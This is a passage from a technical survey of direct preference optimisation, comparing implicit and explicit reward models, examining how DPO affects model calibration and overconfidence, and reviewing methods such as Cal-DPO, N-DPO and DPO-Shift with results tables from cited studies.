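Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, HH or Chatbot Arena conversations. They measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the model's own training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows their results averaged over the three training sets.

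| Base model | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On the same dataset, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Across the experiments, the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

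The drop that both kinds of reward share on unfamiliar data is much larger, between 10 and 14 points on these averages. Some of it may reflect harder or noisier test pairs. Still, replacing the implicit reward with an explicit one recovers only a small part of the loss.

Lin and colleagues also varied one thing at a time with Gemma 2B. In one test, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source, but a different model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

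After training on Chatbot Arena, however, the implicit reward from Gemma 2B beat the explicit one by about 1 point on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, against 56.3% for the explicit one. After training on HH or UltraFeedback, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

The gap affects models trained with these rewards. In iterative DPO, a model writes several responses to each new prompt, and the responses that a reward scores highest and lowest become the next training pair. For a Gemma 2B model that had already been through ordinary DPO, two such rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit one.

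### Why paraphrases cause trouble

The two kinds of reward model differ only in their last step. An explicit model computes its score from a hidden vector summarising the whole response, while an implicit one adds up the log ratios of the response's individual tokens. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between them to this difference.

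They prove a result for an extreme case in which the hidden vectors are fixed and every training response is a single token. The softmax total cancels in the difference between the chosen and rejected log probabilities, so training changes only the output vectors of those two tokens. Any two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep equal implicit rewards, and accuracy on them stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the hidden vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

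The implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer responses. Words that fit the same context compete for probability, so a training step that makes one expression of agreement more likely can make another less likely. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four fixed expressions of agreement, and the rejected responses were four fixed expressions of disagreement.

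Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were again 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time. Training used only eight distinct responses, which encourages reliance on exact wording far more than a normal dataset would.

A larger test used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. Explicit reward models were usually more accurate on the ordinary test set, even after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for these models, the implicit reward did as well or better. The results were similar after training on mathematics, except that both kinds of reward scored close to the maximum on the ordinary test set.

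This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit models outperformed the implicit reward on nearly all other datasets. Their main test sets were mostly chat and summarisation, so the test data may have differed from the training data more in wording than in subject. The RewardBench results only partly support this explanation. On reasoning questions, the implicit reward led by almost 12 points after training on Chatbot Arena but trailed by 11 after training on UltraFeedback.

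### Whether writing is harder than judging

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues instead that DPO generalises less well because it learns to write good answers, which is generally harder than telling good answers from bad. The paper also finds that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well. It attributes this to large vocabularies with many rare tokens, and reports that removing the log-softmax step from the implicit reward improves it. This improvement is compatible with the token-level account, since softmax makes similar words compete for probability.

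Razin and colleagues dispute the first point. They prove that an implicit reward can separate every correct answer from every incorrect one by a margin of $m$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{m/\beta}$. With $m = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model's chance can still be below 1 in 10¹⁵.

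An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles showed that a model's implicit reward can identify valid answers that the model can't generate. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. A model with 1 billion parameters was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. When asked to produce a route, the first model never found a valid one, even for the networks in its training data.

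## Effects on calibration

A probability is well calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. A model trained with DPO provides two probabilities that can be checked this way. The reward margin gives the probability that judges prefer the chosen response, and the token probabilities give the model's confidence in an answer, which should match how often such answers are right. An inflated margin makes the preference probability too high by definition, but it is less clear how much inflated margins contribute to overconfidence in answers.

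### Agreement with judges

A reward margin of 5 implies that 99.3% of judges would choose the same response. If only 80% would, the predicted probability is 19 percentage points too high. To check for such errors, a developer can group held-out pairs by predicted probability and count how often the labels agree with the prediction in each group. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses this kind of test.

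The scores are easy to correct afterwards. If judges agree 80% of the time on pairs with a margin of 5, dividing those margins by 3.6 gives the correct predicted probability of 80%. This helps a developer who uses the implicit reward to score responses, but it leaves the language model and its outputs unchanged.

A model can be well calibrated about judges' preferences but poorly calibrated about facts. Suppose 70% of judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The implicit reward margin that matches this preference rate is 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. At β = 0.1, training the model to that margin multiplies the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right one's by about 4,800.

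### Measuring confidence in answers

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

The groups are equally large, so the ECE is 12.5 points, or 0.125.

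A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the AUROC is 0.58.

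Lowering the two confidence levels to 70% and 55% would bring the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.58, because the order of the answers would stay the same. A useless model can also have a low ECE. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a Llama model was trained only to reduce calibration error, its ECE fell to 0.0002 and its accuracy on four-option questions fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

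### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues blame poor calibration after preference training on preference collapse, in which a model favours the chosen response more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} > P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

Some researchers argue that the overconfidence a model learns from its training pairs spreads to new pairs and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

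A small β is enough to cause collapse in this sense, even without an inflated margin. The left side uses the trained model's own probabilities, not their ratio to the reference model's. As an earlier example showed, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 can turn an 80% preference into a probability of 99.9999%. Inflation would make the collapse worse.

Xiao and colleagues measured confidence on multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities of the letters A to D to sum to one. They compared calibration at the pre-trained, SFT and DPO stages of a Llama 3.1 model from the Tulu project. They describe pre-trained models as typically well calibrated and the DPO model as significantly overconfident. The comparison fits their account, but they did not test whether the models that collapse most on preference pairs are also the most overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

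The three DPO models among Xiao and colleagues' four main models had an ECE between 15.55% and 20.10%, and the fourth, Vicuna 7B, had 14.22%. These figures don't measure how common poor calibration is, because the researchers picked models with notably poor calibration and did not choose the official Llama 3.1 8B, which did fairly well in their tests. They class Vicuna as an RLHF model but describe it as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. If that description is complete, Vicuna became overconfident without any preference training.

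### SFT and DPO from the same starting point

A fairer comparison is between versions of one model trained in different ways on the same questions. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, using 5,000 training examples per task. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

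| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT did best on all three measures. DPO also improved the ECE, but much less. The starting model had been through reinforcement learning and was already overconfident. The result is therefore evidence that DPO corrects overconfidence less well than SFT does, not that DPO causes it.

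Xie and colleagues attribute DPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy. If confidence stays near 100%, every extra right answer narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. This explanation fits the classification tasks but not the two trivia tasks. On those, accuracy fell by almost a point, yet ECE also fell, from 0.255 to 0.172 without retrieved documents and from 0.158 to 0.123 with them. The two trivia tasks accounted for more than a third of the average improvement in ECE.

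On trivia questions without documents, the model's confidence stayed near 0% or 100% for most answers, but DPO changed the accuracy at which it switched from low to high. Before DPO, the model was 98% confident in a group of answers of which 34% were right. Afterwards, its confidence was near zero in groups with accuracy up to 27% and near 100% in groups with accuracy of 62% or more. The training data included pairs about whether an answer was correct, so DPO probably taught the model to judge correctness better but not to express degrees of doubt.

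Nearly all of the fall in AUROC comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average on the other six tasks was 0.81 both before and after DPO, so in this experiment DPO did not generally reduce the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The difference between SFT and DPO is easiest to see in the least confident tenth of answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Both models got 58.1% of these answers right, but the SFT model's average confidence was 60.7% and the DPO model's was 96.9%.

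Xie and colleagues explain this through the training objectives. SFT moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If the answer is "yes" for 70% of the questions in a group the model can't distinguish, the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. DPO instead fits preferences relative to the reference model. Xie and colleagues paired each right label with a randomly chosen wrong one, so "yes" would be preferred in 70% of the pairs for these questions, and the loss would be lowest at a reward margin of 0.85. With their β of 0.05, that margin corresponds to a 17-nat shift in the log-odds of "yes" over "no". If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the ideal DPO model would be more than 99.9999% confident in "yes".

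*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a general theory, which predicts calibration for models trained with the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and SFT. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but does not rule it out.

SFT does not always fix poor calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how well confidence scores identify poor answers after SFT. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, the result for a score based on average token probability rose from 0.064 to 0.345 over the full training run, while the result for a score based on beam search fell from 0.094 to −0.238.

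### Does the size of the margin matter?

Most studies compare models before and after preference training, so they can't separate the effect of the reward margin's size from the effects of everything else DPO changes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating this effect. They varied β and training length, and also tested a version of DPO that limits the reward margin.

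One study measured overconfidence on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It defined a "confident error" as a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. It also tracked the gap between the two highest token scores at the start of each answer. This first-token gap differs from the reward margin, which compares two complete responses, each scored relative to the reference model. A model can have a large first-token gap on a question unlike anything in its preference data.

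For the β test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback:

| Model | First-token gap | Confident errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.61 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| DPO, β = 0.20 | 3.79 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| DPO, β = 0.10 | 3.90 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |

The ECE rose steadily as β fell, but the effect was small compared with the existing miscalibration. At β = 0.20, the model made slightly fewer confident errors than before DPO. Because a lower β also turns the same reward margin into a larger change in probability, the test links overconfidence to how far the model moved from its reference, which does not necessarily vary with the reward margin.

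Longer training had a larger effect. The capped version in the next table replaces the reward margin $m$ in the DPO loss with $\min(m, M_{\max})$, so a preference pair stops affecting the model once its margin reaches the cap. The cap $M_{\max}$ is at most 3.8, and is lower when the reference model spreads its probability over several ways to begin its answer.

| Epoch | DPO: confident errors | DPO: accuracy | DPO: ECE | Capped: confident errors | Capped: accuracy | Capped: ECE |
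|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 0.279 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 1,610 | 47.5% | 0.298 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 0.391 | 1,559 | 47.6% | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 1,480 | 47.6% | 0.363 |

ECE levels are not comparable between the two experiments, since 1,630 confident errors correspond to an ECE of 0.377 in one and 0.282 in the other. Within the longer experiment, the cap prevented the growth in confident errors and the loss of accuracy, which is the most direct evidence that large reward margins contribute to overconfidence.

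The cap did much less to protect overall calibration. The ECE rose by 0.128 under ordinary DPO and by 0.084 under the capped version, so about two-thirds of the increase remained with the cap. Accuracy and the first-token gap hardly changed in the capped run, which means something else made the model's confidence less reliable. Ten epochs is also far more training than most developers use.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. In the one-epoch test, the capped version gave almost the same first-token gap (about 3.69) and ECE (about 0.362) at all three values of β. Huang and colleagues say the cap makes the model independent of β, but the formula alone would not do this, because a cap of 3 on the reward margin allows a log-ratio gap of 15 nats at β = 0.20 and 60 nats at β = 0.05.

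The effect also depends on the starting model. In Qwen3-8B, DPO did not cause runaway growth of the first-token gap, and the cap made little difference. Margin size therefore appears to be one of several causes of overconfidence, and it matters most in long training runs.

### Repairing confidence

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's token scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the distribution without changing the most likely answer. A developer chooses the number that gives the best calibration on a set of questions with known answers.

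Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned their four models on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They then tested the models on 2,000 questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
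|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% | 12.12% | 6.79% | 6.88% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% | 8.52% | 2.24% | 3.31% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% | 13.25% | 11.60% | 2.25% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% | 13.18% | 9.91% | 4.24% |

On familiar kinds of questions, fine-tuning reduced calibration error from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning calibrated two models much better than temperature scaling did, while temperature scaling was slightly better for the other two. Win rates on AlpacaEval changed by no more than 1.3 points, so fine-tuning did not undo the benefits of preference training. All the calibration tests used multiple-choice questions, and the method may work less well for free-text answers.

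Training on the questions as well as the answers raised accuracy further, to 83% for the Llama model, but left an ECE of 9%. Xiao and colleagues explain the remaining calibration error with a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. They leave open how to calculate this threshold for a real model.

An earlier repair dealt with models' stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning gave more high ratings than their SFT versions. To find out why, the researchers attached different ratings to the same response and compared the rewards. Both a separate reward model and a DPO model's implicit reward scored responses higher when they carried high ratings, even if they were rejected responses.

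Their remedy for DPO, called CDPO, adds two comparisons to the loss. Writing $h$ for a high rating and $l$ for a low one, and leaving out the prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big) - w\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c,h) - \hat r(y_c,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r,l) - \hat r(y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

The added terms reward high confidence after a chosen response and low confidence after a rejected one, with $w$ setting their weight. The method doesn't need to know which answers are correct, but it treats the chosen response as correct. The confidence ratings are also random numbers within a high or low range, so the model learns when to be more confident but not how confident to be.

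Leng and colleagues tested CDPO on a Mistral 7B model that had already been trained with DPO. When the model answered directly, without written reasoning, its average ECE over six datasets was 0.395, almost the same as the SFT model's 0.396. Further training with CDPO lowered it to 0.264, but ordinary DPO on the same additional responses lowered it to 0.325, more than half of the improvement. On SciQ, a set of science questions, CDPO had a much higher ECE than ordinary DPO (0.097 against 0.015). More DPO therefore does not always make stated confidence less reliable, and the preference data seem to matter a great deal.

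*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also uses DPO to improve calibration, but it pairs two versions of a response that differ only in their confidence in each claim. The preferred version has lower confidence in the wrong claims and higher confidence in the right ones. This avoids CDPO's assumption that a preferred response is a correct one. It also prevents DPO from lowering the loss by learning some other difference between the versions.

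Other methods use the pre-trained model as a guide, since it is often better calibrated than the post-trained model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts the post-trained model's confidence to match the pre-trained model's, without labelled answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) extends the idea and tests it on models trained with DPO and GRPO. Neither method helps where the pre-trained model is miscalibrated. *Cal-DPO* (2024) calibrates the scale of the implicit reward, not confidence in answers.

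### What overconfidence costs

Calibration matters most when a system uses confidence to decide what to do next. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as asking a person to check it, the system should skip the check only when the answer has more than a 95% chance of being right.

Huang and colleagues' results show how this rule would work for two versions of Mistral 7B. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, 4% of the base model's were wrong, which is within the limit, compared with 25% of the instruction-tuned version's. Accepting one of the instruction-tuned version's high-confidence answers without a check would therefore cost, on average, five times as much as checking it. The two versions differ by all the training after pretraining, so DPO may not be responsible for the higher error rate.

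Asking the model again is a weak safeguard against confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced the confident errors, the instruction-tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tried five methods without further training, including a vote over several samples and a prompt encouraging the model to express uncertainty. None removed more than 8.3% of confident errors, and the uncertainty prompt also eliminated about a third of the correct answers.

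DPO can also make a model worse at checking its own work. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), the starting model flagged 67.8% of its errors when it verified its answers. After two kinds of DPO training, the figures were 44.7% and 46.3%, although accuracy had improved. A system that escalates only the answers these DPO-trained models flag would miss more than half of their errors.

Developers may not notice these problems, because benchmarks seldom penalise overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even when its guess is unlikely to be right.

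Xie and colleagues measured how much overconfidence harms retrieval when a system looks up documents only if the model's confidence is below a cutoff. With the overconfident starting model, raising the cutoff from 10% to 90% increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. At the 90% cutoff, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, compared with 17.8 points when the system always searched. After SFT, the same change in cutoff increased the share from 2% to 84%, and a cutoff of 70% achieved 95% of the possible gain while searching for 58% of the questions.

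They did not repeat this test with the DPO model, but a confidence cutoff would probably give little control there too, because the model's confidence on the same trivia questions was close to zero for about 40% of answers and close to 100% for half.

A developer can recover some control by ranking questions by confidence and, for example, running a search only for the lowest 60%. This can work even if most confidence values round to 100%, provided the system stores enough decimal places to rank them. But a rank does not give the probability that an answer is wrong, which is needed to decide whether a search or a human check is worthwhile.

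## What happens when the fall is prevented

If a model gets worse because chosen responses become less probable, preventing that drop should make it better. Several research groups have built methods that do this, but their results test the idea imperfectly, because a method that keeps chosen responses probable often also keeps the model closer to the reference model, which can improve quality by itself.

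### Anchoring the chosen response

The most direct remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight α:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

In 2024, several groups, including Pang, Yuan and colleagues in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, proposed adding a negative log-likelihood term for the chosen responses to the DPO loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term made the chosen responses more probable instead of less.

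α is hard to choose. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) points out that the upward push on the chosen response now has the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. At β = 0.1, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays constant. With α = 1, the SFT part is 20 times larger at the start and 84 times larger at a margin of 2. But if a developer averages the SFT loss over tokens, α = 1 on a 250-token response amounts to a weight of only 0.004, so the same setting can dominate training or barely affect it.

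A large α can also raise the log probability of the rejected response. An SFT step on the chosen response raises its log probability in proportion to $\|g_c\|^2$ and changes the rejected one in proportion to $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$. DPO lowers the chosen response exactly when the inner product is larger, so in those pairs the SFT step raises the rejected response more than the chosen one. The table applies this to the earlier example with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, at the start of training with β = 0.1. The changes are in units of the learning rate.

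| SFT weight α | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.03 | +0.07 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| 0.1 | +0.35 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +3.95 | +4.80 | −0.85 |

A small weight fixes the problem in this pair, but a weight of 1 reverses the preference learning.

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

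$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_c))\big)$$

This loss differs between the two outcomes that had the same DPO loss in the first worked example. When the implicit rewards are 1 and −1, the loss is still 0.127. When they are −1 and −3, a penalty weight of λ = 5 raises it from 0.127 to 3.05. But the protection is incomplete, because the loss still falls as the rejected response becomes less probable. If the rejected response fell by 80 nats instead of 30 in this example, the loss would return to 0.127 even though the chosen response was no more probable than before. Cho and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms.

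Im, Danieli and colleagues (*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, 2026) tested both remedies on three models trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change, in points, on seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. N-DPO is their method, explained below.

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
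|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

Both remedies gave lower win rates than plain DPO on every model. On the multiple-choice tests, DPO-Positive beat DPO on all three models and the SFT term on two. These tests usually compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so a method may score higher by preserving probabilities even if the model's own writing gets no better.

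The worst result, a win rate of 4.1% for Llama with the SFT term, is weak evidence against keeping chosen responses probable. That model's implicit reward ranked only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% under DPO. The model had failed at the preference task, which can happen when α is too large.

### Fixing the reward level

*Cal-DPO* gives each implicit reward a target of its own, where DPO constrains only their difference. Writing $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

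$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\ell_c - \ell_r) + \Big(\ell_c - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\ell_r + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Cal-DPO's targets correspond to implicit rewards of ½ for the chosen response and −½ for the rejected one, so every pair has a target margin of 1 however strongly people prefer the chosen response. During training on UltraFeedback, the reward of the chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO.

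A model can't meet these targets in general. Suppose judges would choose half of a model's own responses and reject the other half. At β = 0.1, the targets require each chosen response to become e⁵, or about 148, times as probable, but these responses already hold half the total probability, so their combined probability can at most double. The model can reach the target only on particular training responses, which start with almost no probability.

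Im and colleagues' N-DPO fixes the combined probability of the two responses. It first takes the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, $\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and then adds a penalty to a length-normalised DPO loss:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)^2$$

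If two 100-token responses both start with a typical token probability of 37% and the rejected one drops to 30%, the penalty is zero only if the chosen one rises to about 44%. The rejected response's log-probability then falls by 20 nats and the chosen one's rises by 17.

The penalty keeps the pair's share of probability, measured per token, from moving to other responses. Im and colleagues say displacement happens because the DPO objective doesn't keep the rewards normalised, but a language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty can't restore a missing normalisation.

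In the Llama runs, the penalty reduced the fall in the chosen responses, and N-DPO had the highest win rate in the table for all three models. The gain over DPO for Llama is 15%, although the paper's abstract reports more than 20%. An ablation without the penalty did worse, so dividing by length does not fully explain the improvement. Adding the same penalty to SimPO gave less consistent results: the win rate fell slightly for Mistral and Llama and rose from 5.2% to 8.7% for OLMo, where the multiple-choice scores dropped by almost 5 points.

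Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the fall. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens' log ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in each response was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole response 22,000 times less probable. The probability of a chosen response can therefore fall sharply while most of its tokens stay about as likely as before, which helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while making good examples less probable. N-DPO mostly shrank these extreme falls and left the other tokens almost unchanged.

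### Fixing the margin

Reward distillation corrects the size of the margin without anchoring either response. Fisch and colleagues, who also analysed the bag-of-words model, first train an explicit reward model $r$ on the preference data, then train the language model to match its reward differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)^2$$

The target margin is finite and differs from pair to pair, so this loss addresses reward inflation directly. It depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so both responses can still become less probable together. A "pessimistic" version adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is large when the trained model assigns little probability to responses that are likely under the reference model. This penalty also covers responses outside the training pairs.

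In their main test, Fisch and colleagues relabelled summaries with an "oracle" reward model and built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the longer summary won no more than half the time, all the distilled versions received higher oracle rewards than DPO and IPO. The best version in that range selected its target from five reward models with different length biases, often matching the one whose bias was opposite to that of the training data.

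DPO with the KL penalty but without distillation performed no better than the distilled versions. This suggests that the reward model's finite targets mattered more than keeping the policy close to the reference model.

The gain was much smaller on ordinary data. On the helpfulness part of the HH data, the five-model version beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat the SFT model in 64.2%. In a direct comparison, the distilled model won 49.7% and DPO won 46.9%, with the rest tied.

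### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

With $f = 1$ this is the DPO loss, and lowering both log probabilities by the same amount doesn't change it. With $f = 0.95$ and β = 0.1, lowering both by 100 nats reduces the expression inside the brackets by 0.5, which raises the loss. With $f$ above 1, lowering both by the same amount would reduce the loss. When Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

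The DPO-Shift paper proves that, to first order, a step of DPO-Shift differs from a step of DPO by an amount proportional to $1 - f$. The chosen response becomes more probable than under DPO if the two responses' gradients have a positive inner product, which was true of 71.4% of the test pairs. The tradeoff is a lower reward margin, which the paper predicted for 81.7% of pairs. A smaller $f$ strengthens both effects.

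On held-out chosen responses, a Llama 3 8B model trained with $f = 0.95$ had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so the typical token had a probability of 22% instead of 5%.

Because $f$ can take any value, DPO-Shift lets researchers raise the chosen responses' probability gradually and see whether quality also improves. The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10, as judged by GPT-4o.

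| $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The setting that kept chosen responses most probable, $f = 0.5$, gave the worst score for both models. Values near 1 roughly matched DPO. Only three of the ten fixed values beat DPO for Llama, and none did for Qwen. Some schedules that varied $f$ during training did better, scoring up to 7.04 for Qwen, but picking the best of 16 settings on an 80-question test can produce a gain that size by chance.

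Yang and colleagues report clearer wins over DPO in a head-to-head comparison. However, they gave their judge the dataset's reference answer and instructed it to consider how close each response came to that answer. This criterion favours a method designed to keep such answers probable.

A fixed $f$ treats all pairs alike, including those whose rejected response is still likely and worth suppressing. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, replace it with a gate that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

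$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - g\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and training treats $g$ as a constant in the gradient. The gate is almost fully open at $s = 0.37$ and half open at 0.1. At 0.05, it reduces the rejected response's contribution to 8%. The squeezing effect motivates this design, because it is strongest when training pushes down an already improbable output.

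The table gives changes in nats for Pythia-410M, a small model, trained on the HH data.

| Method | Log-ratio gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
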